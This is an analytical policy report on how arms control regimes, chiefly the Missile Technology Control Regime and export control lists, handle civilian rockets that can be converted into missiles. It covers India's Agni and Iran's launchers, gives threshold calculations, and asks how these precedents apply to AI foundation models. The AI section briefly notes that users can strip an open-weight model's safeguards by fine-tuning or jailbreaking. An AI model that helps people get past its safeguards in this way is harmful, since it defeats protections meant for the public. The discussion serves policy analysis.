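# Arms control precedents for civilian systems easily converted to weapons, and their use for AI models

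## What conversion means and which rules have dealt with it

A dual-use product has both civilian and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of European Union law on these products, includes software and technology as well as physical goods. The EU's list of dual-use items ranges from nuclear materials to lasers, computers and navigation equipment. Most of these items can only form part of a weapon. A gyroscope, for example, has to be combined with many other parts. A smaller number of civilian products are nearly complete weapons when they leave the factory, and it is much harder to write rules for them.

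Conversion is the work that turns a civilian system into a weapon or a part of one. A space rocket becomes a long-range missile once engineers replace the satellite with a warhead and enable it to survive re-entry and hit a target. A camera drone becomes a small bomber when its owner hangs a grenade under it with a release hook. An AI model that helps programmers find faults in their own software might become a tool for attacking other people's software after some further training, or perhaps none. The amount of work varies enormously, and whether a rule is sensible depends largely on how much is needed.

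A latent weapon is a civilian system that a government treats as a weapon because of what it could do after conversion. The standard case is the space launch vehicle, a rocket built to put satellites into orbit. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of states that restrict their exports of missiles and related goods, describes the technology in such a rocket as "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile, and its members control both under the same entry on their control list. The label involves a forecast, because a government that refuses to sell the engine is acting on what a later owner or government could do with the rocket, even though the current owner may only want to launch weather satellites.

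### Treaties, suppliers' arrangements and national law

A treaty binds the states that join it under international law and can forbid an activity outright. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and has a standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Erath (2026) points out in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have still killed thousands of people since 1993.

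Suppliers' arrangements are looser than treaties. States that make a sensitive product agree among themselves to be careful about selling it, without a binding obligation and without consulting the buyers. The Australia Group, made up of 42 countries and the European Union, coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons in this way. It stressed in a statement that every participant keeps sovereign control over its own licensing and enforcement (Australia Group, 2026). Such an arrangement can revise its list without waiting for parliaments to ratify the changes, which helps when the technology moves fast. However, each member is also free to interpret the common rules loosely when a large sale is at stake.

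These rules apply to companies through national export law. The UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) uses code letters to mark where entries came from: M for the MTCR, C for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and A for the Australia Group. According to the European Parliament, the EU's list implements four suppliers' arrangements and one treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. A firm that ships a listed rocket part without permission breaks British or German law rather than the MTCR, because the MTCR places no duties on firms.

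### Lists, licences and the presumption of denial

A control list is a catalogue of technical descriptions. If a product fits one of them, the exporter needs a licence before the product leaves the country. Under EU law, a person who transmits an item electronically is also an exporter. According to EUR-Lex, applicants must tell the authorities the end-user, the country of destination and the end use, and exporters must keep records for five years. An authority can license sales to one customer, or to several customers in several countries, for up to two years. For destinations that raise little concern, including Japan and the United States, the EU has general authorisations, which cover exports that meet set conditions.

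The American rule on missile goods is a fair example of how officials assess export applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls dual-use exports, sets out the rule in *Missile technology*. Exporters need a licence for every destination except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Officials weigh the specific end use, how much the item would add to a missile programme, the capabilities and purposes of the recipient country's missile and space programmes, the country's non-proliferation record, and any guarantees it offers. They refuse the export if they conclude that it would make a "material contribution" to the spread of missiles.

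Under case-by-case review, the applicant starts from a roughly neutral position. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it. How strong the reason must be depends as much on practice as on wording. In *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, published in 2026 by the Washington research centre CSIS, Sean Wilson, a former White House director of international space policy, complains that the United States applied the presumption for decades as a flat policy of denial, even for close allies, although the national interest could overcome it. Wilson advocates freer space exports, but the complaint points to a real gap in drafting. If a rule doesn't state the grounds for overcoming the presumption, officials can treat it as a ban or as a formality.

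### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the MTCR in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 1992 its members widened the aim to chemical and biological weapons. By the MTCR's own account, it is an informal political understanding among what are now 35 states, which make decisions by consensus. Its Guidelines set out a common export policy, and its Annex lists the items the policy covers. Category I holds the most sensitive items: complete rockets and drones able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km, their major subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets, and the factories that make them. Members are to presume denial for all Category I exports, whatever their stated purpose, and the Guidelines prohibit exporting the factories at all. Category II holds less sensitive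 parts and materials, many with ordinary civilian uses, and complete systems that reach 300 km with a lighter load. Members judge Category II exports case by case. The regime has no secretariat or inspectorate, so when one member doubts another's conduct, the two governments discuss it directly.

Two rules partly limit members' discretion over exports. Under the MTCR's "no-undercut" policy, a member that wants to sell something another member has already refused to sell must consult that member first, though no member can veto another's exports. The regime itself has no penalties, but American law requires sanctions in some cases against foreign firms and governments that export controlled missile goods, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. In January 2025 the Biden administration ordered more flexible review of some Category I exports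 to partners with strong export controls (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*, 2025). Eight months later the Trump administration went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025) reports that it did this by reinterpreting the Guidelines on its own, which left the text shared by all 35 members unchanged.

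### What a rule can catch

The drafters of a rule for a convertible product have to choose what triggers it: what the product can do, what its maker designed it for, who will use it and how, or the act of conversion. The MTCR's documents contain all four triggers.

A capability threshold covers every system that can reach a stated performance. Item 1.A.1 of the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers any complete rocket system that can deliver at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km, figures based on the weight of an early nuclear warhead and the shortest distance for a strategic strike. The same sentence lists ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles and the sounding rockets that scientists use to study the upper atmosphere. An engineer can work out range and payload from the design, so nobody has to guess at intentions. The drawback is that the rule treats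 peaceful rockets and missiles identically.

Under a design test, officials consider what the developers set out to make rather than how the product performs. The same Annex controls production facilities "specially designed" for Category I rockets, which roughly means equipment with no other use. A general-purpose machine tool is not covered, even in a workshop that makes missile parts. This leaves much ordinary industry uncontrolled, but it also favors makers who can convince officials, truthfully or not, that a product had a civilian purpose from the beginning.

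Lists of either kind go out of date and miss items, so governments also control exports by user and use. Since 2003 the MTCR has required all its members to have a catch-all control, which is a licence requirement for unlisted items when the exporter knows, or the authorities have said, that they may be meant for a prohibited use. The *Security Export Control Handbook* from Japan's trade ministry, METI, distinguishes list control, which covers weapons and high-performance dual-use goods, from catch-all control, which covers nearly everything else except things like wood and food when the end use or end-user gives cause for concern. A catch-all control is only as good as the information behind it, because an exporter will ship the goods if neither it nor its government suspects a problem.

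The last option is to allow the product but forbid its conversion. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, if an item on the Annex could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the exporting government must first obtain a promise from the recipient's government. The recipient must agree to use the item only for the stated purpose and not to modify or copy it without consent. This is in principle the most precise of the four options, because it forbids only the harmful step and still permits satellite launches. But it depends on someone detecting the conversion, and the MTCR has no body responsible for doing so.

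### Two ways to be wrong

Any of these rules can fail by restricting harmless civilian trade or by failing to cover a real weapon. A small case illustrates each failure.

In the spring of 2000 Japan's trade ministry decided that Sony's new games console, the PlayStation 2, needed a special export permit because it could process high-quality images quickly, as missile guidance systems do. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* reported that Japanese law required a licence to export more than $472 worth of goods with military uses. A console cost $376, so a traveller who took two abroad without a licence risked up to five years in prison. Sony had by then sold 1.4 million consoles in Japan. *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) reports that the ministry was already simplifying the procedure by 18 April. The damage was probably slight, since Sony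 expected to get its permit. But the episode shows how consumer products can reach a level of performance that sounded military when officials chose it. Sony's spokesman said at the time that competitors were catching up and the rules would need review.

The opposite failure occurred with Chinese-made trucks sold to North Korea, which used them to parade a new long-range missile in 2012. Chinese officials told the United Nations that six of the trucks had been "lumber transporters" when sold and could not carry missiles. North Korea had given an official guarantee about their use. A UN panel quoted by The Washington Times (2013) thought it most likely that North Korea had deliberately broken the guarantee and converted the trucks. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research organisation, the manufacturer had advertised the eight-axle off-road model for hauling lumber,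 coal and fuel, while also building related vehicles as missile launchers. *North Korea apparently used China timber hauling truck* (The Japan Times, 2017) reported that an identical truck carried the missile in what North Korea called its first intercontinental test, in July 2017. UN sanctions already banned shipments of military hardware to the country, but controls on dual-use vehicles were far less strict.

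China could have prevented this sale by refusing to sell North Korea any heavy off-road truck, but that would also have stopped sales to genuine loggers. As long as officials know only what the product is, they can't reduce the risk of wrongly approving a sale without raising the risk of wrongly refusing one, or the reverse. To reduce both, they need to know more, such as who the buyer really is or what has happened to the truck since delivery, and finding that out requires money and access.

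### Why AI models may be a different case

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The same model may draft letters, translate, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send requests over the internet, so that they can refuse a request or close an account. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, but the same technique can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

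Converting a model is probably cheaper than converting a rocket. It requires no launch pad, metal or propellant, only a copy of the weights, some examples to train on and time on suitable computers. It may also be harder to detect. A missile test shows up on radar, whereas a computer used for fine-tuning looks the same from outside whatever the training is for, and the result is another file of numbers. A supplier also cannot cut off access once the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments and developers handle open-weight models, notes that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can get past its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning or by jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks,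 Recommends Solutions*, also finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open.

But removing a model's safeguards is not the same as making a weapon. A model that will answer any question about nerve agents may answer badly, and its user may still lack the chemicals, laboratory and skill, much as the owner of a space rocket may still lack a warhead. Other harms could require almost no further work. A model that is already good at finding software faults may need no conversion before someone uses it to attack another person's network, and a rule against modifying models would not prevent that. The comparison with rockets therefore has to be tested for each model and kind of attack, by asking how much work remains after the download and whether outsiders could detect it.

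## Estimating how much a space rocket shortens the path to a missile

Conversion distance is the amount of work needed to turn a civilian product into a usable weapon. When it is short, a government that waits for signs of conversion will probably act too late. Specialists have argued for decades about how long this distance is for space rockets, and a few countries have supplied evidence.

### Parts that serve both purposes

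Space rockets and long-range missiles are both built in stages, each with its own engine and fuel, which fall away as they burn out. The two can share engines, propellants, airframes and staging mechanisms, according to *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (Brockmann and Raju, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Factories and launch equipment carry over too, according to *Emerging National Space Launch Programs* (Chow, 1993), a study by the research organisation RAND for the Pentagon. Chow also cites a calculation that using two stages instead of one increases the range of an 8,850 kg solid-fuel missile with a 500 kg warhead from 675 km to 1,000 km.

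Upper stages transfer less well to missiles. A satellite needs enough sideways speed to stay in orbit, so a launcher's upper stage can push gently for a long time, roughly parallel to the Earth's surface. A warhead follows a higher arc, and on a steep climb a weak engine wastes much of its fuel holding up the rocket's weight. Engineers who convert a launcher may therefore need a new upper stage even if they keep the first stage unchanged.

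The weight a launcher can put into orbit is a poor guide to the warhead it could carry. Hitting a target 3,000 or 4,000 km away takes much less speed than reaching orbit, so the same rocket can carry a heavier load. Iran's Qaem-100 launcher (also spelled Ghaem-100) can put only about 80 kg into orbit, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Yet in a letter reported by the defence publisher Janes, European governments that had modelled it as a missile with a 500 kg warhead concluded that it would give Iran a "rapid route" to an intermediate-range missile. Such missiles have a range of 3,000 to 5,500 km, and those with a longer range are classed as intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

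Estimates differ most on guidance, because the accuracy a missile needs depends on its target. Many satellites can tolerate an error of more than a kilometre or correct it with their own small engines, whereas most warheads cannot correct theirs. Chow compared a Scud, the Soviet-designed missile common in developing countries, with an American ICBM. Half of all Scuds land within about 1,000 metres of a target 300 km away, and half of the ICBMs land within about 100 metres at 10,000 km. A launcher's guidance system could therefore be too inaccurate for an American ICBM but still better than a Scud's. Mediocre guidance is enough for a nuclear attack on a city. The Wisconsin Project's *The Link Between Space Launch and Missile Technology* cites a congressional inquiry, the Cox Committee, which judged most launcher guidance systems accurate enough for such an attack. The committee also found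 that China used the same guidance system on its Long March 2 and 3 space rockets and on a missile aimed at the United States.

### What the missile still lacks

The largest missing part is usually the re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects a warhead from heat and stress as it falls back through the atmosphere, and which a satellite launcher does not need. Longer-range missiles re-enter faster, which increases the heat and stress, so a shell that works at a range of 1,000 km may fail at 4,000 km. Tal Inbar, an Israeli analyst quoted in The Week's *Khorramshahr or Qaem 100* (2026), said that a body that survives such a flight is very difficult to build. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, told The Express Tribune (2026) that Iran's space programme allows it to launch a very long-range missile, but that the country is still far from having a re-entry vehicle that can bring a nuclear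 warhead down intact. The warhead must also fit inside the shell without unbalancing it in flight, and detonate at the right moment.

Some work on re-entry can pass as civilian. Scientists recover experiments from sounding rockets, and some satellites return film to Earth in canisters. Chow warned that engineers learn about re-entry from both, and that wind tunnels can reproduce some of the conditions without a flight.

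The missile also needs to be ready to launch at short notice. A crew can assemble and fuel a space rocket slowly, in good weather and without coming under attack. A mobile missile has to launch quickly from wherever it is, which favors solid fuel or liquids that can be stored in the tanks. Super-cold fuels such as liquid hydrogen boil away, so crews have to load them shortly before launch. Readiness matters less for a first strike. Chow pointed out that a country striking first could use a liquid-fuelled rocket that is slow to prepare and sits on a fixed pad, since it would choose when to launch.

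The next step is flight testing. Early American small launchers needed an average of 57 flights to reach 75% reliability, according to Chow. Even that reliability would alarm a satellite owner, but a government that mainly wants to frighten its neighbours might deploy a missile long before reaching it.

### From the Scout to Agni

The best evidence that civilian rocketry can end up in a missile comes from India. In *India's Missiles* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1989), Gary Milhollin, an American critic of loose export controls, traced the route back to November 1963, when the United States launched a sounding rocket from Indian soil. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, a young Indian engineer, trained in the United States for four months in 1963-64. He visited the NASA centre that had conceived the Scout, a cheap four-stage solid-fuel satellite launcher, and the range where NASA was flying it.

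In 1965 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, asked NASA what it would cost to develop an Indian version of the Scout, how long it would take, and whether the United States would help. NASA replied in March that India could buy Scouts for scientific research, but that the State Department would have to decide on any transfer of the technology. It still sent India unclassified technical reports on the design. Kalam went on to build the SLV-3, India's first satellite launcher. Like the Scout, it had four solid-fuel stages. It stood 23 metres tall and could put 40 kg into orbit. One of its three launches between 1979 and 1981 succeeded.

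On 22 May 1989 India tested Agni, a missile with an SLV-3 motor as its first stage. It reportedly flew about 1,000 km. Its designers meant it to carry a one-ton payload about 2,400 km, far enough to reach cities in southern China. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi called it a research vehicle rather than a weapons system, but said it gave India the option of precise non-nuclear strikes at long range.

The evidence of civilian origins is much stronger for some parts of Agni than for others. The first stage almost certainly came from the space rocket. India had only one booster that held nine tons of solid propellant, and after the test both Indian and foreign sources described the missile's first stage and the space rocket's as identical. The civilian origin of the guidance system is an inference. India never described Agni's system, but its space agency had spent years on a joint project with West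 Germany to guide satellites, and Indian reports described a rocket computer built around the same family of Motorola chips. Milhollin reasoned that Indian engineers could hardly have ignored what they had learned. Indian officials said the heat shield was made in India, though German scientists had trained Indian colleagues in the composite materials that suit such a shield. The second stage came from the military program. Indian sources called it a shortened Prithvi, a short-range missile, and the Wisconsin Project later traced it to a Soviet anti-aircraft missile.

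Accounts differ on whether the SLV-3 was itself a copy of the Scout. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article called its design "virtually identical" to the Scout's, and the Wisconsin Project's later presentation called it an "exact copy". Indian accounts acknowledge the interest in the Scout and Bhabha's approach to NASA, but they stress that India developed the rocket itself, building on its experience with sounding rockets. They also note that the Scout steered its first stage with vanes in the exhaust, while the SLV-3 used a completely different method. This difference rules out an exact copy, but a borrowed layout is still quite plausible because the two rockets match in size, fuel and number of stages. In either case, the first SLV-3 launch came some fourteen years after NASA's letter, so Indian engineers still had most of the work to do after receiving the American reports.

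### Has anyone converted a whole launcher?

In March 2018 Michael Elleman and Mark Fitzpatrick published a report on Iran's missiles with the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation. SpaceWatch.Global quotes them as saying that no country had ever converted a satellite launcher into a long-range ballistic missile. They gave technical reasons, starting with launchers' generally weak, long-burning upper stages, which suit orbits better than missile trajectories. Missiles also have to meet very different operating requirements, and their payloads have to survive re-entry. Iran's large Simorgh launcher would be exposed to attack during long preparations on a fixed pad. They accepted that launcher programmes may help a country develop an ICBM, but argued that the help had never been decisive.

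Agni is consistent with the claim about conversion. India built a new missile by putting a stage of military origin on top of one stage from its four-stage civilian launcher, the SLV-3, and adding a heat shield. The missile had a range of about 2,400 km, far short of intercontinental range. The claim that the help was never decisive is harder to defend, at least if it extends to missiles of Agni's range. The SLV-3 motor was the only large booster India had, and without it India would have had to develop or buy another before Agni could fly.

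One side counted complete vehicles, and the other counted parts and skills. The difference matters when drafting a rule, because a control on individual stages and the training needed to make them would have covered Agni, but a ban on converting complete launchers would not have.

### Missiles that became space rockets

Countries have more often developed space rockets from missiles than missiles from space rockets. The Soviet Union and the United States both put their first satellites into orbit on rockets developed from ballistic missiles, and Brockmann and Raju describe India and Argentina as the most prominent countries to have gone from space rockets to missiles. Israel's Shavit launcher appears to come from its Jericho missile, according to the IISS study *Ballistic-missile Proliferation and the Rise of Middle Eastern Space Programmes* (Sheldon, 2024). Iran developed its first launcher,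 the Safir, from its Shahab-3 missile.

In such a country, a rule aimed at the launcher comes late because the missile already exists, but the launcher can still help extend the missile's range. A state with a good 1,000 km missile may learn from satellite launches how to separate stages or cast bigger solid motors, and then use those skills in a missile that flies several times as far. An estimate of the conversion distance therefore has to start from what the buyer already has, since the same rocket stage might save one country ten years and another almost no time.

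### Iran's launchers and the American estimates

Iran's space launchers differ greatly in how well they would serve as missiles. Army Recognition's *Is the US right to see an intercontinental ballistic missile threat* describes the Simorgh as a 27-metre rocket that probably uses a cluster of Shahab-3 engines. The Simorgh put three small satellites into orbit in January 2024 after a string of failures. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which also controls Iran's strategic missiles, runs a separate space programme with the Qased and Qaem-100 launchers.

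| Launcher | Stages | Launch site | Approximate payload to low orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simorgh | Two, liquid fuel | Fixed pad | 250 kg |
| Qased | Liquid first stage, solid fuel above | Transportable launcher | 50 kg |
| Zoljanah | Two solid, one liquid | Mobile, by Iran's account | 220 kg |
| Qaem-100 | Three, solid fuel | Mobile launcher | 80 kg |

Elleman and Fitzpatrick's objections apply well to the Simorgh, but they fit the Qaem-100 poorly because it needs no fuelling before launch and has no fixed pad. They wrote before Iran had flown the Qaem-100. The re-entry problem remains for both rockets.

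American officials have tried to estimate when Iran could turn its space launchers into an ICBM. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, wrote that Iran's work on launchers would "likely shorten the timeline" to an ICBM. That May the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran could use its launchers to develop a militarily viable ICBM by 2035 if it decided to (The Washington Times, 2026). In a one-page graphic, the agency also projected that Iran would have 60 such missiles by that year, which seems inconsistent with making the estimate conditional on Iran's decision. In February 2026 President Trump said that Iran was working on missiles that would soon reach the United States, but two sources in a Reuters report said the 2035 estimate had not changed (The Times of Israel, *Trump’s claim on Iranian missile development said unsupported by US intelligence*). Intelligence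 agencies repeated the estimate in their annual threat assessment the following month (Washington Examiner, *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*).

The estimate "by 2035 if Iran decides" doesn't show how long conversion would take, because it gives an end date but no starting date. A decision in 2025 would leave ten years for the work, and a decision in 2032 would leave three. An official who wants to know how much warning to expect can't tell which figure the agencies had in mind.

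The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) assessment used information available up to 14 March. Six days later, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iran reportedly fired two missiles at Diego Garcia, a joint American and British base about 3,800 km from its territory. One missile failed in flight and an American interceptor destroyed the other. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, Barton and Niranjan, 2026) records confirmations from the Israeli military and the British defence secretary, and a later statement by the US defence secretary. Iran, which had long claimed to keep the range of its missiles below 2,000 km, denied the launch.

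If Iran used a modified space launcher, the attack would be the first real exception to the claim that nobody had converted one. Kasapoglu (2026), in *Iran's Attempted Strike on Diego Garcia and the Emerging Strategic Threat*, argues that it probably did, most likely the Qaem-100, because Israel's chief of staff had described a two-stage missile and Iran's Khorramshahr missile has only one stage. In The Insider, Sam Lair also considers the Guards' solid-fuel launchers more likely, arguing that a Khorramshahr could fly that far only with a warhead too light to be useful. RUSI's *The United Kingdom* (2026) raises the possibility that the missile was an improvised Simorgh. But rocket specialist Markus Schiller told SIPRI that the Khorramshahr was still the obvious candidate. It might just cover the distance with a very light warhead, and because that warhead separates in flight, observers could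 have mistaken the two objects for two stages.

Kasapoglu suggests that Iran may have partly or fully solved the re-entry problem, but the launch is weak evidence for that. One missile never completed its flight, and the Consortium identifies the interceptor that hit the other as an SM-3, a type built to destroy missiles above the atmosphere. Neither warhead seems to have reached re-entry, the stage of flight that Inbar and Albright regard as the hard part.

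Two later developments change the estimate in opposite directions. American and Israeli strikes had already destroyed parts of Iran's satellite and rocket programmes by the time of the launch, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran’s strike attempt on Diego Garcia reveals missile range*. The Jerusalem Post's *Russian engineers helping Iran develop ICBMs to target US, report claims* relays a December 2026 Wall Street Journal report that engineers from Roscosmos, Russia's space agency, were developing launchers with Iran. The work involves the technology behind an engine that powers some ICBMs, according to International Business Times' *Russia Has Been Aiding Iran During the U.S. War* (2026). Such help shortens the work on propulsion but not on the re-entry vehicle.

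### Are commercial rockets moving away from missiles?

Sheldon argues that launchers and missiles have "decoupled" in most countries, with Iran and North Korea as the exceptions. Commercial firms want rockets that can land for reuse, place satellites precisely and release many of them in one flight, none of which a missile needs. International customers and partners also make it harder to hide a weapons programme inside a commercial one.

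Brockmann and Raju see the opposite trend among the smallest rockets. Cheap, light satellites have created demand for small launchers, which carry up to 2,000 kg to low orbit, and micro launchers, which carry up to 500 kg. Some of the new designs use solid-fuel boosters and may travel by road, so that customers can quickly replace a broken satellite. Armies want the same features in missiles. Brockmann and Raju compare these rockets with medium- and intermediate-range missiles rather than ICBMs. They worry that if the launch market shrinks, foreign missile programmes could try to acquire sensitive equipment and skilled engineers from struggling start-ups.

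Both views can be right, since a reusable heavy rocket and a solid-fuel micro launcher have little in common beyond their purpose. A rule that treats all space launchers alike will be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Size alone is also a poor way to distinguish them, because the smaller rocket may make the better missile.

### RAND's test of economics and safeguards

In 1993, Chow asked whether a new launch programme would be profitable. If it were, refusing to help would deprive a developing country of income. Chow used Brazil as the test case because its figures were available, and generously assumed that it would win as many customers as Israel or India could. A small launcher would still lose $50 million in present value, measured in 1992 dollars. Small and large launchers together would lose $250 million with licensed foreign technology and $850 million without it.

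Missile sales changed the result. With foreign technology, a programme that built both large and small launchers and also sold missiles would make a profit of about $70 million. One that dropped the large launchers might make $250 million, the highest profit of any case. If other suppliers also sold missiles, however, even the best case became a loss of $40 million. A country that had already invested in launchers would thus have a financial reason to sell missiles. Chow concluded that suppliers should withhold launch technology and instead offer to launch other countries' satellites at a fair price.

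The dollar figures reflect the launch market of their time. Small satellites have since created many more customers, and companies such as SpaceX have made launches much cheaper, which increases demand but makes it harder for a newcomer to compete. A loss-making programme is a reason to look more closely at its purpose, but the loss doesn't prove military intent, because governments also pay for prestige and independence. Chow considered these motives and found them weak, though Sheldon thinks they now matter a good deal in Iran.

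Chow then asked whether inspections modelled on nuclear ones could make launch assistance safe. In this hypothetical scheme, an international agency would supervise all critical rocket parts, factories and launch sites, and members would give up flight tests of missiles beyond an agreed range, such as 300 km. Chow thought the agency could probably stop the theft of parts about as well as nuclear inspectors prevent the diversion of uranium. But the scheme would fail for other reasons. Engineers would still apply what they learned from launchers to the shorter-range missiles that the rules allowed. They could also test a powerful rocket on a steep path so that it landed within 300 km. And a country that quit the scheme might have a longer-range missile within months, or within two to five years for ranges well above 1,000 km, while other governments argued about how to respond.

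The estimate of months rests on Iraq, which first tested its 600 km Al-Husayn missile in August 1987 and began firing it at Iran about seven months later, launching 189 by the end of April 1988. Western intelligence agencies had dismissed Iraq's announcement of a successful test as propaganda. But Al-Husayn was a modified Scud, so it is evidence of how fast a country can extend the range of a missile it already has, and only weak evidence of how fast it could convert a space rocket. Chow's estimate of two to five years is more relevant to conversion, though it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The objection about knowledge is stronger, because inspectors cannot take back what engineers have learned, and such knowledge had already helped produce Agni.

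### A checklist for conversion distance

The same estimate is possible for other civilian products. It should cover five things.

1. Missing parts. Name the weapon first, then list what the product lacks for that use. A rocket meant for a city lacks less than one meant for an airfield. Leave out anything the likely buyer already has.
2. Time. Count from the decision to convert until the first usable weapon, and state both ends. Give a separate figure for a buyer with experience of similar weapons.
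3. Cost. Compare the price of conversion with the price of building or buying the weapon by another route. The civilian product contributes only the difference.
4. Tests. List the trials that the weapon needs and the civilian product doesn't, and check whether the owner could pass them off as civilian.
5. Visibility. Find the first step that outsiders could recognise as military, and work out how long they would then have to act. If that step is the final flight test, the warning may last only a few months.

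## Setting a capability threshold: the Missile Technology Control Regime

In 1983 a group of American officials did roughly what the first item on that checklist recommends. They named the weapon they feared, a simple nuclear missile built by a country new to making them, and worked back to the kind of rocket it would need. Two of their figures became the Category I limits of 500 kg and 300 km.

### Where the numbers came from

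The officials were a Pentagon working group that met on 3 June 1983. Six months earlier, President Reagan had ordered the government to hinder the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. The best account of the meeting is in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995), a history by one of the American negotiators. Tom Karako, a missile specialist who wants to loosen the regime, reprints the main passage in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*.

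A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a worrying country was likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. Based on this estimate, the group set the payload figure at 500 kg, near the bottom of the range.

The officials based the range threshold on Korea, the most compact theatre to which they expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. Planners there would want to keep their launchers well behind the demilitarised zone and hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 km. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, ties the figure mainly to the Middle East. Speier's account is more convincing because he was a participant and explains how the group measured the distance.

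The third figure was an accuracy of 10 km, meaning that half the missiles would land within 10 km of the target. The officials estimated that errors smaller than about 10 km would not significantly reduce the damage from a 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a spread-out city. The MTCR's definition of a Category I rocket has no accuracy test, but its entry on guidance sets covers those accurate to within 3.33% of the range, which is 10 km at a range of 300 km.

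The payload figure is the less reliable of the two that define a Category I rocket, because it rests on one specialist's forecast of other countries' bomb designs. A lighter warhead needs a smaller rocket, and a chemical or biological warhead may need a much smaller one. In January 1993, the members addressed this gap by adding a strong presumption against exporting any missile, listed or not, that a member judges to be intended for weapons of mass destruction (Ozga, 1994). This again required members to judge intentions, which a performance limit is supposed to avoid.

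Item 1.A.1 of the MTCR Annex applies both limits to "Complete rocket systems (including ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles, and sounding rockets)". The words in brackets took a long time to agree because, according to Bowen, the United States needed some 18 months to persuade all its partners that controls on missile technology would fail without controls on space launch technology. Space launch controls would affect ordinary dual-use trade and could damage joint space projects and relations with developing countries.

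The negotiators left out manned aircraft, although a fighter-bomber can carry 500 kg much farther than 300 km. At the press conference in 1987, an American official said there was no feasible way to control aircraft as tightly, because countries had traded them for decades and the market was worth tens of billions of dollars a year. China, which exported missiles, later called the omission a double standard. Whoever sets a threshold must also choose which class of product it applies to, and an established trade can determine that choice.

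### Why small satellite launchers are over the line

A launcher for 300 kg satellites sounds as if it should fall below a 500 kg limit. A rough calculation shows why it doesn't. Assume that the Earth is flat, that there is no air, and that the rocket reaches its full speed immediately. A payload thrown at the best angle, 45 degrees, then lands at a distance of

range = v²/g

where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². To reach 300 km, v must be √(9.81 × 300,000), which is about 1,716 m/s, or 1.7 km/s. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 km/s. Because the energy of motion rises with the square of speed, each kilogram in orbit has about 21 times the energy of a kilogram thrown 300 km.

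Carrying 500 kg instead of 300 kg would slow the launcher down. But even if the extra 200 kg halved its speed, the payload would still leave at 3.9 km/s and land about 1,550 km away, five times the threshold. So the launcher is in Category I, as is almost any rocket that can put a commercially useful satellite into orbit.

Sounding rockets can also meet the threshold. Under the same assumptions, a rocket fired straight up climbs to v²/2g, half its maximum range. One that lifts 500 kg of instruments to a height of 150 km could therefore carry them to a range of 300 km, even if it normally lands close to the launch pad.

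The Annex rules out the obvious ways to understate a rocket's range or payload. Governments must calculate range with full tanks on the path that takes the rocket farthest, ignoring any operating restrictions, so a manufacturer can't keep a rocket out of Category I by promising to fly it steeply or with half-empty tanks. A space launcher's payload includes the satellites and the adapters that hold them.

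### Trading payload for range

A manufacturer might instead advertise a rocket that carries a heavy load just under 300 km. The rocket would travel farther with a lighter load, and the MTCR Annex tells governments to "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload when they review an export.

Consider an invented single-stage rocket with a dry mass (everything except propellant and payload) of 1,100 kg. It carries 3,700 kg of propellant, and its exhaust leaves at 2,300 m/s. Gravity and air resistance cost it 500 m/s during the climb. Its final speed is

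v = 2,300 × ln(starting mass ÷ mass after the burn) − 500

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a payload of 1,200 kg the rocket weighs 6,000 kg at the start and 2,300 kg after the burn, so it reaches about 1,705 m/s. Putting that speed into the flat-Earth formula gives a range of 296 km.

| Payload | Starting mass | Mass after the burn | Final speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 kg | 6,000 kg | 2,300 kg | 1,705 m/s | 296 km |
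| 800 kg | 5,600 kg | 1,900 kg | 1,986 m/s | 402 km |
| 500 kg | 5,300 kg | 1,600 kg | 2,255 m/s | 518 km |

This rocket is a Category I system because it can carry 500 kg for 518 km, even though a brochure could truthfully give its range as 296 km. To keep it out of Category I, the designer would have to build smaller tanks, which would hold a little under 2,600 kg of propellant if the dry mass stayed the same.

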